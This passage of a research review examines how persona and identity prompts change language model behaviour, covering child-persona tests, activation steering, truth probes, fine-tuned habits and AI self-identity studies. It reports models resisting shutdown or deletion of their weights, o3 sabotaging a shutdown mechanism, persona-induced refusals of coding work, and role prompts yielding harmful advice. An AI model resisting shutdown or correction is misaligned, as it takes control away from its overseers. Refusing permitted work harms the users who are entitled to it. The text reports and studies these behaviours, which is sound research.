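The reply format also matters, because Opus could write any text around its code, while the models in Han's tasks could give only a number or a single word. Opus mostly added a disclaimer and then wrote the code anyway. Those responses resemble the profile results, in which the persona changed the self-description far more than the work. The persona clearly changed the work itself only when Opus refused.

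Han and colleagues chose two behaviours in advance and combined the results of 12 models, whereas Salomon and colleagues noticed the refusals afterwards, in only one of their two models. Someone who gave the agreeable characters ordinary requests and read the replies closely might find unexpected behaviour there too.

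## Child personas that know more than a child

Recent models playing a ten-year-old mostly don't make a ten-year-old's mistakes, though they should make some if models generally extend an identity to behaviour the prompt doesn't mention. A child's identity implies limited ability at least as plainly as Linnea's did, since few ten-year-olds read as well as an adult, while some librarians can program.

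### Maxi's chocolate

An earlier study had more encouraging results. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. Each conversation contained a false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken. In one task, a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, his mother moves it to a drawer, and the parent asks where Maxi will look. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, but by four and a half most children know that he will look in the cupboard. In the other, the child finds pencils in a candy box and has to say what a twin sister would expect to find in it.

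The plainest prompt introduced a transcript of a child of a given age talking to a parent, without saying what the child could understand. On the five-step scale, the child's generally limited ability was *implied*. The specific mistake of saying "drawer" was only *associated*, because someone who hasn't read about the test wouldn't expect it from the words "three-year-old".

Another prompt had the model explain, as an expert, how children's understanding of other minds changes with age, and then use that explanation to continue the conversation. This is close to *named*, although the model wrote the description itself. The last prompt opened with about 100 turns of a real child's recorded speech and gave no age, so it provided a sample of behaviour instead of an identity.

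Overall, older simulated children wrote longer replies and gave more correct answers. But GPT-4 was often right about Maxi even when simulating a one-year-old. One of these replies was "Cup-cup! Choco!", which sounds like a toddler and is also correct.

There were only twelve conversations with the plain prompt for each combination of age, task and model. With six correct answers out of twelve, the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%, so the trend across ages is more reliable than any single result. Milička and colleagues used well-known tasks so that they could compare the models with children, but the models had probably read about the ages at which children fail these tasks. A model might not imitate a child as well on a task whose typical mistakes aren't described in any textbook.

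### Fifth-graders who get nearly everything right

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used much more data, from a reading test in Norway in which 2,359 pupils in grades 4 to 6 answered questions about 156 texts. For each of 1,198 of these pupils, a model playing a fifth-grader answered the same questions the pupil had.

The real pupils in this group averaged 68.7% correct, while the six models averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%. The real pupils' scores were widely spread, but those of both Gemini models clustered near 100%, with averages of 97.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 98.5% for the more capable Gemini 3.7 Flash. The study doesn't include the models' scores without a persona, but no score can exceed 100%, so the persona can't have lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's average by more than 1.5 percentage points, or any model's by more than 4.4.

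The prompt asked for the answer a typical ten- or eleven-year-old would give, which makes the case *mirrored*. It also included the cue sentence "The student may not always answer correctly," so the mistakes were *named* too. The models made hardly any mistakes even though the prompt mentioned them. If they had made more, we couldn't have attributed them to the identity alone.

Balog and Bakken emphasise that the stronger Gemini model's scores clustered more tightly. This mostly follows from its higher average. If a model answers each of *n* questions correctly with probability *p*, and the answers are independent, the standard deviation of its score is

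√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Each pupil answered about 30 questions, so the formula gives 3.0 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 2.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. All the simulated pupils also had the same description, so nothing in the prompt made some of them better readers than others.

The model may have scored high even though it judged correctly what pupils know. It had to give a typical pupil's answer to one question at a time, and most pupils got most questions right. On true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, success rates were most often between 70% and 80%. A model that always gave the most common answer would therefore score far above the average pupil. Scores by question type could test this explanation, because pupils usually failed the 44 questions that asked them to tick every correct option, and a model giving typical answers should often fail those too.

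The researchers then limited how much of the text the model could use. In one version, it read the text, wrote down at most four facts and answered from those facts alone. In another, it saw the question first and chose at most two relevant facts. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The last column gives the correlation between how hard each question was for the simulated pupils and how hard it was for the real ones.

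| Method | Gap from pupils' average (percentage points) | Correlation of question difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Another group of real pupils | 2.6 | 0.90 |
| Fifth-grader prompt | 28.5 | 0.29 |
| Told to get 65–70% right | 7.3 | 0.34 |
| Two facts chosen for the question | 23.8 | 0.45 |
| Four facts chosen before the question | 3.1 | 0.30 |
| Four facts drawn at random from twelve | 3.0 | 0.32 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.41 |

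When the model was given only four facts from the text, its average score came close to the pupils'. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the gap shrank from 29.8 points to 9.1. But the model still did poorly on different questions from the ones pupils found hard, and random guessing matched the pupils' pattern of difficulty better. An adult who could remember only four facts would also fail questions about the rest of the text. The improvement therefore came from withholding information, and the persona may have contributed nothing. Balog and Bakken claim only that limiting the information makes the results more realistic, not that it reproduces how a child reads.

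### Characters who should fall for trick questions

On the reading test, it's hard to say which mistakes a child persona should make. Tests of *cognitive reflection*, the tendency to check one's first answer, are more specific because their questions have a tempting wrong answer, called a lure. One question asks how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people give the lure, 27, but a hole contains no dirt.

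*Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) compared 473 British and American adults with simulated people in seven runs of four models. Each run had 471 personas, each with demographic details, personality scores and a reflection level from 0 to 4. The researchers set these levels using people's scores on a published four-question test. This makes the case *described*, and if a model has learned the test, a low level could be a strong cue to give the tempting wrong answers. The personas also took a new four-question test, for which the prompt gave no level.

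In all four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every persona got full marks on both tests, whatever its level. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell for lures, more often at lower levels, but between 49% and 85% of their personas still got full marks, compared with fewer than 10% of people. On the published test, Sonnet 5 had the same overall lure rate as people, 33.3%, but half of its personas made no mistakes.

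The three models that made mistakes extended the stated level to the new test, which is a kind of generalisation, but too uniformly. Their scores on the two tests had correlations between 0.88 and 0.97, compared with 0.36 in people.

Weatherhead and colleagues also asked for written decisions about whether to keep a restaurant booking despite conflicting reviews and whether to take a medication that a video had criticised. They compared how people's and simulated people's behaviour changed with their score on the new test. With each extra correct answer, people's odds of consulting regulators or official guidance rose by a factor of 1.33, and simulated people's by 1.23 to 1.54. People's odds of asking friends or family about the medication also rose, by a factor of 1.24, but simulated people's fell slightly (factors of 0.85 to 0.93). Of five links between score and behaviour that were reliable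 in people, Sonnet 5 and Gemini reproduced three and DeepSeek one.

This comparison excludes Sonnet 4.6 because its test scores never varied. The stated level never made the model give a wrong answer, but it did affect the model's decisions. The odds that a persona would consult regulators rose by a factor of 1.48 to 1.76 per level, depending on the run.

### Announcing a limit and enacting it

A model can state a persona's limit by writing "I'm not a developer", or enact it by writing the code a non-developer would write, perhaps a function that fails on an empty list. Both fit the identity, but they require very different things of the model.

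A model can announce a limit using only the label and a familiar phrase. To enact the limit, it has to predict which mistake the person would make and how often, then give an answer it would otherwise avoid, since developers generally train models to be correct. Declining a task is closer to announcing a limit, because the model doesn't have to get anything wrong.

This may be why the librarian persona produced disclaimers and refusals while the child personas produced so few mistakes. Much of ChatGPT-3.5's drop in accuracy under its disability and religion personas also came from declining to answer. The child studies therefore don't contradict those results, but they are a reason not to expect a model to do a task badly just because it says it lacks the skill.

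In one of the conversations about Maxi, the model played a two-year-old and correctly answered "Cupboard!" But in the same reply, it added a note that children of that age may not understand that others have different beliefs.

In the Norwegian study, the models could reply only in a fixed answer format, so they could not add a remark such as "I'm only ten". For a fairer comparison with the librarian, researchers could ask a fifth-grader persona to write a sorting function and allow any text around the code. The output might include a comment that the class hasn't learned programming yet, followed by a correct function.

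Enacting a mistake may also take more reasoning than avoiding it. On a smaller panel of 150 personas, Weatherhead and colleagues found that turning off the reasoning models do before answering cut the lure rate from 17.3% to 2.3% for Sonnet 5 and from 12.7% to 1.1% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. People, by contrast, tend to fall for a lure when they don't stop to think. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't show the same drop, as it gave only one lure in 2,400 answers, with reasoning on or off.

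### Could training hide the inference?

Someone who thinks models generalise from identity could reply that the model makes the inference but training keeps it from affecting the answer. The model may infer that a three-year-old would say "drawer" and still say "cupboard", because its developers rewarded correct answers. The word "downplay" in the title of the Maxi study similarly suggests that a model's answers can understate its abilities, though Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, calls that title a "semantic shortcut". If the reply is right, the near-perfect scores still show no trait generalisation, which concerns what a model does, but they don't show that the model failed to connect the identity with the mistakes.

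Sonnet 4.6 offers some support for the reply, since the reflection level influenced its decisions. Weatherhead and colleagues also gave it 100 personas at the two lowest levels and added a sentence saying that plausible wrong answers were "correct role performance, not errors". The lure rate rose from zero to 10.2%, and half of the personas fell for at least one lure. The model may have been avoiding mistakes it already associated with these personas, or it may have just followed the added sentence, which names the behaviour. Giving the same permission to personas at level 4 would help separate these explanations. If they fell for the lures just as often, the model would probably be following the sentence. If only the low-level personas did, it must have used the level to decide who would make the mistake.

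The Norwegian study gives mixed evidence. Balog and Bakken told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a below-average reader who got 65–70% of questions right. This barely changed the gap between its score and the pupils' average, which went from 27.9 points to 27.7. Since the model didn't make the mistakes even when directly told to, its high score as an ordinary fifth-grader is weak evidence of what it had inferred from that persona.

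Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, by contrast, made far more mistakes when given the same description. Its training therefore didn't prevent mistakes altogether, although the model had made very few when the prompt said "5th-grade student" and hinted that pupils make mistakes. Even with the explicit target, its pattern of difficulty still differed greatly from the pupils'. Gemini may be unable to predict which questions children find hard, in which case its training isn't suppressing an accurate inference.

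A more direct test would be to ask the model, outside any role, what share of fifth-graders would get each question right and which wrong answers they would choose. If its predictions matched the real pupils' results while its answers in character stayed nearly perfect, that would show the model had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. To find out whether training was the cause, researchers could compare the model with a version from before its developers trained it to be a helpful assistant. Milička and colleagues suspected that such training had made GPT-4 too accurate when it played a young child, but they couldn't check because the earlier version wasn't available.

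## What a role prompt changes inside the model

A model playing a ten-year-old may associate that age with certain mistakes and still give the right answer, so researchers can't tell from its replies alone whether it made the association. To help explain where unstated behaviour comes from, researchers working with open models can examine the numbers a model computes before it replies. They can also train a model to associate a new habit with a kind of person, then test whether a prompt describing such a person brings out the habit.

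### Learned associations or borrowed words

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. Much of that writing is by or about people, and some statements and actions in it tend to appear together. For example, text about librarians probably mentions catalogues more often than other text does, and may more often include someone referring a question to another department. The hypothesis is that when a prompt names a kind of person, the model becomes more likely to produce whatever accompanied that kind of person in its training text, including behaviour the prompt doesn't mention.

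The competing view is that a role changes only the model's wording. The model uses a librarian's phrases but otherwise responds as it would have without the role. Most of Opus's replies as Linnea fit this view, since they give a disclaimer and then code.

If roles work through learned associations, a role should change how the model processes a sentence that the model didn't write and the prompt doesn't mention. A *base model*, which has learned to predict text but hasn't been further trained as an assistant, should also distinguish between roles. And if researchers train a model on text that links an arbitrary habit to a kind of person, a prompt describing such a person should bring out the habit. If roles change only the wording of the model's answers, the model should process the sentence as it would without the role, and the habit should not appear.

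Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, had already described a range of explanations for role-play. At one extreme, a model stitches together phrases from its training text without regard to meaning. At the other, it simulates a character in psychological detail. An intermediate possibility, close to the hypothesis here, is that the model has learned how certain types of agents tend to behave but doesn't understand why.

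Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if its developers added a given passage to the training text. In one example, an early version of Anthropic's assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the passages that most influenced this reply shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about unrelated subjects such as Anglican bishops. For a model with 52 billion parameters, they included one scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay and another in which a man is dying of thirst in a desert. The larger model seems to have drawn on how characters behave when they face their own end.

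The method captures only small changes around a finished model, and the researchers could search only part of the training text. They also found that a passage had much less influence when its parts came in the reverse order of the prompt and reply. If that holds for roles, text that introduces a librarian and then shows what she does would teach the association better than text that shows the behaviour first.

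### 275 roles and one direction

As a model processes each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which later layers use. We can think of such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and of the difference between two points as a direction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the directions that separate roles in three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They worked in five steps:

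1. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.
2. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. It also gave 1,200 replies as itself, either with no system prompt or with one such as "Respond as yourself".
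3. A judge model sorted the replies by whether the model fully played the role, showed some of its attributes while still calling itself an AI, or didn't play it. The researchers discarded the replies that didn't play the role.
4. For each role, they averaged the activations over all the tokens in the remaining replies, usually at a middle layer. They call this average a *role vector*.
5. They then compared the model's ordinary replies with those in which it fully played a role:

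Assistant Axis = average for ordinary replies − average of the role vectors

This direction closely matched the main way the role vectors differed. Evaluators, consultants and tutors were near the model's default character, while ghosts, bards and hermits were far from it. The roles were arranged along that main direction in almost the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

These averages can't rule out the surface view, because they come from replies that the model had already written in character. A page of ghostly verse will produce different activations from a business memo, whoever wrote it. When Lu and colleagues gave Gemma's base model the replies that the assistant version had written, its three main directions were much the same as the assistant version's, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 (1 means the same direction). This supports the prediction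 that distinctions between roles already exist in base models. But the base model had only read those replies, so the directions may reflect the style of the text rather than role-playing.

### A researcher, with and without steering

*Steering* provides a stronger test. While the model writes, researchers add a multiple of a direction to its activations and leave the prompt unchanged:

steered activations = original activations + strength × direction

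If steering a model along the direction changes its replies, the direction influences what the model writes. Lu and colleagues gave the models 50 roles that lie close to the Assistant end, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Models usually accept these roles while still calling themselves AI. Lu and colleagues steered the models away from the Assistant end and asked them about their identity, with questions such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?"

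One prompt described Llama 3.3 as a researcher who systematically gathers, evaluates and synthesizes information. When asked who it was, the model without steering replied "I am a researcher" and repeated the description almost word for word. It then said it had no personal experiences and mentioned its training data. With steering, it called itself "a weaver of threads, a seeker of truth" and did not mention its training.

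The unsteered answer fits the surface view, since it contains little about researchers beyond what was in the prompt. The steered answer is very different, but it sounds mystical, not more like a researcher. Lu and colleagues found that strong steering often produces this style whatever the role, so it isn't evidence of what Llama associates with researchers.

Other replies add more relevant details. When Llama played a planner, it gave its name as Ethan Thompson without any steering, although the prompt gave no name. When Qwen played a debugger, it gave its own name without steering, but with steering it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. The quoted prompt didn't mention that career, though it fits a debugger. But the prompt was the same with and without steering, so we can't attribute Alex Carter to the prompt alone.

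Steering along the internal direction also changed the substance of advice, not just its tone. Under prompts designed to make models play harmful characters, the three models gave harmful answers between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without those prompts. Steering towards the Assistant end reduced the rate of harmful answers significantly. When one prompt made Llama an eco-extremist, the unsteered model suggested vandalism and cyberattacks against businesses, while the steered model suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. However, these prompts had described characters who were likely to comply with harmful requests.

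In a further experiment, the model first answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful question, such as what strategies it used for a ransomware attack. The first reply's position on the axis correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance doesn't fully explain the rate. We would expect this difference if each role brought its own associations.

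### Prompts written to bring out the role

Whether the demon's answers were *unstated* behaviour depends on what its five prompts said. Claude Sonnet 4 was told to write prompts that "command the model to exhibit the role", and was given three samples for a programmer. One described a programmer "that loves to spend time debugging and problem solving", and another called for someone who comprehensively explains the complexities of different libraries. On the five-step scale, these behaviours are *described* or *named*, much like Ron's short code.

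A role vector may therefore combine what the prompt requested with what the model added. The judge also removed replies that didn't express the role, so the vectors show what happens when a model plays a character, not how often a short label is enough to make it play one. As in the disability experiments, a test of unstated behaviour would need bare labels such as "You are a programmer." If the activations under a bare label moved in the same direction as under the detailed prompts, the model would be supplying at least part of the character itself.

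### What Darwin would have believed

Researchers can avoid the problem of in-character text by measuring activations on sentences that the model didn't write. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) did this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with 15 personas: ten historical figures and five general types from past eras. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that runs on a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. They then put statements in the user's turn and recorded the probe's score at the end of each one, before the model replied.

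One statement for the Charles Darwin persona was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, which is false but which Darwin would probably have believed. The researchers compared such statements with false ones on the same topics that the persona would have rejected, using 120 of each kind per persona. If a role changed only the model's wording, it should affect both kinds equally.

In Llama 3.3, the system prompt raised the probe's scores for false statements the persona would have believed, relative to the others, for all 15 personas. The prompts described the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge, so they partly mirrored what the character would know. But they are unlikely to have listed 120 mistaken beliefs, so the model probably supplied most of the connections between the persona and the statements, as the association hypothesis predicts.

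Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting changes what a model says but has little effect on what it represents as true. Even training the models further on 300 in-character answers raised the score for the persona's mistaken beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the trained models maintained the persona's false claims only 14.2% of the time. This may help explain the results with child personas, since a model that still represents the right answer as true can easily give it.

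The researchers acknowledge that the probe may detect how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than whether the model treats it as true. That would weaken any conclusion about belief, but it would fit the association hypothesis, because a claim about the aether is more likely to appear in text connected with Darwin than in a modern textbook.

### Bees, crows and a sarcastic prompt

None of these experiments shows how a model acquired its associations. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) tested this by creating new ones through *fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on a small set of examples. The models learned from the training text, and a system prompt alone can't produce that kind of learning. The researchers used prompts later to test what the models had learned.

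In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 8,000 short stories about people asking for help. The character being asked was polite and helpful in half the stories and dismissive in the other half. When told not to do something, the helpful characters began talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the animals swapped, in case one animal was easier to learn than the other.

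They then tested the model in ordinary conversations in which a user told it not to do something. It adopted the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10%. When the stories instead contrasted people who gave help with polite people who sought it, the model adopted the helpers' habit about 30% of the time and the seekers' habit about 20%. The model picked up habits more often from characters who resembled an assistant, although all the characters were human.

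System prompts that never mentioned bees or crows could reverse the preference. One said only, "You speak in a highly sarcastic, eye rolling style." With this prompt, the model, which had been trained on stories about helpful and sarcastic characters, mostly showed the sarcastic characters' habit. The dismissive prompt had a similar effect, while a prompt for a character who secretly gives bad advice worked less well.

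This is the clearest example so far of a persona producing behaviour that its prompt neither names nor describes, and it is useful evidence about the mechanism. A model can't infer from the meaning of "sarcastic" that it should talk about crows, so it must have learned the connection from the stories.

The effect was also stronger when the prompt more closely resembled the rival character. In another set of stories, the rival was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended each reply in French. The researchers wrote prompts with one, two or all three of these features. With two, the rival's habit became more common than the helpful character's, and with all three, the helpful character's habit almost disappeared. Similar results in a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, suggest that this kind of association doesn't require assistant training.

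Two results make it less likely that the model had only learned a link between words, with its own sarcastic phrases bringing up crows because such phrases came before crows in the stories. First, the model still tended to follow the more helpful characters when the user gave the trigger in the first message, before the model had written anything. Second, in a separate experiment, the stories showed only through body language whether helpers liked or disliked spreadsheet work. After training, Kimi-K2.6 chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 66% of the time if the helpers had liked spreadsheet work and 16% if they had disliked it. The model had inferred an attitude that no character stated, although the test measured only its stated preference and included no spreadsheet work.

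Characters in generated stories may also differ in ways that the researchers didn't intend. The researchers largely avoided this in an experiment with GPT-4.1 by varying only the university named on objects such as a mug or sweatshirt. The model adopted the habit of helpers from elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for helpers from other universities. So an incidental detail about a person can affect which behaviour a model adopts from text.

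These experiments show that training text can tie an unrelated habit to a type of character and that a later prompt can bring out the habit. They don't show that ordinary training text ties librarians to declining coding requests. Half of the 8,000 stories contained one of the two habits, a much higher concentration than any librarian stereotype would have in ordinary text. High concentrations weren't always necessary. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helper giving harmful advice after an insult, and it then did the same in 16% of conversations with rude users. But habits transferred much more weakly to the base model when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling ordinary training data.

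### Similar directions, different behaviour

Measurements of activations can show whether a role changes more than wording, and in Llama 3.3 the probe results suggest that it does. Outside researchers can't yet use such measurements to explain why Opus sometimes declined to write code as Linnea while GPT-5.5 did not, because neither company has released the model weights needed to read or steer the activations. Lu and colleagues studied three open models that were smaller than the leading commercial systems and ran without written reasoning.

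Even with access, similar internal directions wouldn't guarantee similar behaviour. The main direction separating roles was almost the same in Gemma, Qwen and Llama, yet steering them away from the Assistant had different effects. Qwen tended to adopt human personas, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman ones, and Llama did both about equally. Opus and GPT-5.5 might represent a librarian similarly and still respond differently to a request for code, because their developers trained them differently.

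Finding librarian-related activations in Opus wouldn't show why it declined either, since we would expect them whether the model was acting as Linnea or responding to the scope its prompt implied.

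## Telling an AI what kind of thing it is

Almost every role so far has been human, so the models could draw on what people write about librarians, children or Victorian scientists. A developer can also tell the AI what it is, for example that "you" means this one conversation, or the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its replies. No occupational or demographic stereotype describes how a set of weights behaves, so if such a statement still changes what a model does, generalisation from identity doesn't need that kind of stereotype.

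### What "you" could refer to

Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Self*, list six things that an AI's "you" could mean: the weights, a character, a single conversation (an *instance*), a model together with its tools and memory, a succession of related models, or all the copies running at once. They argue that an AI's behaviour depends on which of these it takes itself to be. If a company plans to replace the weights, a model that identifies with them might try to prevent the replacement, while one that identifies with the succession of models could treat it as growing older.

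The difference could matter for safety. In the simulated tests of Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, either a plan to replace a model or a conflict between its goals and the company's was enough to trigger harmful actions nobody had asked for.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) summarizes a study in which Douglas and colleagues set identities through system prompts and measured the effect on a misalignment task. Douglas and colleagues conclude that giving a model a different identity "can shift how it acts as much as giving it different goals". This means only that it happens in some cases, and the size of the effect depends on how much the goals mattered. For example, if a new goal raised the rate of harmful actions from 10% to 12%, an identity could match that effect and still make a barely noticeable difference.

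In the same project's experiments on which identities models prefer, some identity texts contain cue sentences, such as a statement of what the AI values or fears. The weights text and the character text share a paragraph about "stable orientations" towards honesty, helpfulness and curiosity. If a model became more honest with either text than with no prompt, that paragraph could explain it, but it can't explain a difference between the two identities because it is the same in both.

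### Five identities without stated values

Hao and Ho tried to remove all such cues. They gave five open models an identity through fine-tuning to test whether a model that learns only what it is also makes different choices. Because they used fine-tuning, their experiment doesn't show what a system prompt would do.

The researchers wrote definitions of five identities: the weights, the running process, the model family, the model's goal, and its preferences. The weights definition includes "You end when that tensor no longer exists anywhere" (a tensor is an array of numbers). For each identity, they trained every model on 1,200 short dialogues based on the definition. Another model checked that no dialogue stated or implied a preference, desire, intention or value judgement.

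In the main test, an operator proposed to end one of these five things, for example by replacing the weights and deleting every old copy. The old and new versions both met the team's requirements, and the operator left the decision to the model. For each proposal, the table shows the average of the rejection rates that Hao and Ho give for the five models.

| Identity | Delete weights | End process | Retire family | Replace goal | Replace preferences |
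|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 53% | 29% | 39% | 69% | 97% |
| Weights | 71% | 11% | 52% | 52% | 74% |
| Process | 59% | 62% | 72% | 85% | 90% |
| Family | 5% | 3% | 82% | 33% | 41% |
| Goal | 11% | 4% | 38% | 69% | 64% |
| Preferences | 23% | 9% | 71% | 76% | 91% |

On average, models with the weights, process and family identities protected the item that matched their identity more than the untrained models did. Models with the goal identity protected their goal no more than the untrained models did, and models with the preferences identity rejected new preferences slightly less often. The untrained models already rejected new preferences 97% of the time, so there was almost no room for an increase.

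Hao and Ho report increases for all five identities, including 8 percentage points for goals and 24 for preferences. They describe these as changes from the untrained models, but by their own rates, those two figures match a comparison with the other four trained identities instead. The untrained averages are also uncertain because gpt-oss-120b usually declined to decide. For example, it made a decision about deleting the weights in only 9 of 64 attempts.

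Fine-tuning sometimes made the models less self-protective. Models with the family identity rejected the deletion of their weights 5% of the time, compared with 53% for the untrained models. The process identity came closest to making models consistently more self-protective, since it increased resistance to four of the five changes.

In another scenario, the models had to choose three things to carry over to a second deployment. Models with the weights identity ranked their exact weights first 90% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained models.

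### Reasoning from the definition

A model trained on 1,200 dialogues about weights might favour weights simply because they came up so often in training. Hao and Ho didn't include a control with the same number of dialogues about weights but without the words "you are", though another of their scenarios makes this explanation less likely.

In that scenario, the operator proposed to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to another deployment, which was either identical or from an unrelated model series. With the weights identity, the trained models approved the plan 74% of the time when the replacement was identical and 18% when it was unrelated. The untrained models approved 47% and 58% of the time, respectively. The trained models seem to have used the part of the definition under which any identical tensor is "you". If they had merely learned that weights are important,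 they should have resisted both plans, since both deleted the same file.

The results for the process identity support this reading. Its definition doesn't count a copy as the same individual, and models given that identity approved an identical replacement only 11% of the time and an unrelated one 5% of the time.

These results belong at different points on the five-step scale. When asked whether an identical deployment was also them, the models with the weights identity answered yes 70% of the time, while the untrained models almost never did. That identity's definition explicitly includes this answer, so the result counts as *named* and shows only that the models learned the definition.

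Refusing to be deleted is an *associated* behavior. The definition specifies when the model ends but not that ending is bad. The model has to add that part, and characters in its training text usually want to survive, like the spaceship's computer in Grosse and colleagues' example. The refusal doesn't require a stereotype about an occupation or a group, but it may require a broader association between having a self and protecting it. The stated identity then affects what the model protects.

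The evidence that these identities make models favor copying themselves is weaker. Hao and Ho asked the models to approve a copy that would bring no benefit. Average approval rose from 15% to between 42% and 53% for the four identities that allow copies. But approval for copying an unrelated deployment also rose, from zero to between 16% and 29%. In Gemma 4 31B, approval for copying itself fell from 69% before training to no more than 12% with any of the five identities.

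The models also chose how to train a successor. With the family, goal or preferences identity, they trained it to see itself as their continuation 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 4% for the untrained models. The scenario let the model decide, so this choice didn't violate the operator's instruction, although Hao and Ho describe it as doing so.

### Which identities models prefer

A model might also rate one identity above another without doing anything to keep the one it prefers. Douglas and colleagues found that models generally prefer coherent identities. In their first experiment, they gave 15 models one of seven texts as a system prompt and told them that their identity might change. After giving reasons, the models rated a switch to each text from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). The texts had neutral labels and appeared in random order. The averages below leave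 out each model's rating of the identity it already had.

| Text offered | Average rating | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | +0.59 | – |
| Character | +0.58 | – |
| Weights, reworded | +0.58 | The rating depends on the exact wording |
| Professional role of the same length | −0.02 | Models like any text of that length |
| Member of a research programme | −0.81 | Models like any account of what they belong to |
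| Rules only | −0.96 | Models like any detailed instructions |
| Weights, with contradictions | −1.72 | Models like the subject or style, whatever the text claims |

The result for the reworded text largely rules out wording as the explanation, and the result for the professional role largely rules out length. The rules-only text is a less clean control because it referred to tools that didn't exist, which alone might make a model respond to it less favorably.

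The contradictory text appeared in the same list as the coherent version, which may have made the contradictions easier to spot. A follow-up experiment with five models used coherent and contradictory versions of six identities, and no model was shown both versions of the same identity. The coherent version still had a higher average rating for all six.

In a second experiment with 13 models, Douglas and colleagues offered six coherent identities and a minimal one that gave only the model's name and called it an AI assistant. Models given the minimal prompt preferred to switch 84% of the time, and 11 of the 13 rated the character identity highest. Models given one of the six coherent identities usually preferred to keep it, making it their top choice in 75% to 96% of trials, depending on the identity.

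In the follow-up, a contradictory identity still received the highest average rating in 36 of 48 comparisons when the system prompt contained it. Most of these cases came from GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, and Grok often justified its rating by pointing out that the option matched its system prompt. These models may have rated the identity highly because they were following the system prompt, as they would any other, rather than because they were attached to the identity. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 favoured their contradictory identities less often.

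### Which identities models act on

These ratings are self-reports, which predicted behaviour poorly in the personality experiments. Hao and Ho's results are closer to behaviour, since the models approved or rejected specific proposals. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and the models had no tools to act with.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) recounts that in Palisade Research's initial experiments, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The model resisted less when the prompt asked it to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. Models that already avoided shutdown did so more when the prompt said that the computer hosted their only copy and that they would never run again. So the way a prompt describes an AI can affect its actions as well as its answers. But the statement that they would never run again also drew attention to what they would lose,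 so we can't attribute the whole increase to identity.

To help separate identity from the other effects of fine-tuning, *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?* compares models trained to think they are artificial general intelligence (AGI) with models given matched training without that claim. The AGI claim changed actions in some scenarios but not in others. For example, it had no clear effect on shutdown resistance when the scenario didn't present retraining or a new goal as a threat. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, often behaved in worrying ways after the AGI training, but so did their matched controls, and the difference was within the margin of error.

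## Rival explanations and the experiment that would separate them

Matched controls in the AGI experiment showed that behaviour readers would have attributed to the identity also appeared without it. The librarian study needs a similar check, because Opus may have declined to write code for reasons unrelated to Linnea's character. It may have inferred a limit on what the deployment allowed, or reacted to the word "librarian" or to the extra text in the prompt. The contrast with GPT-5.5 may also come from how the two companies train and run their models.

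### Implied scope

A developer who writes "you are a research librarian" has probably built something for a library. A model may infer that the developer wants only library questions answered, and refuse a request for a sorting function even if it also infers that the librarian could write one.

If this explanation is right, the model should decline a request for a pancake recipe about as often as a request for code, even though most librarians can make pancakes. It should also stop declining once the prompt says that other tasks are welcome.

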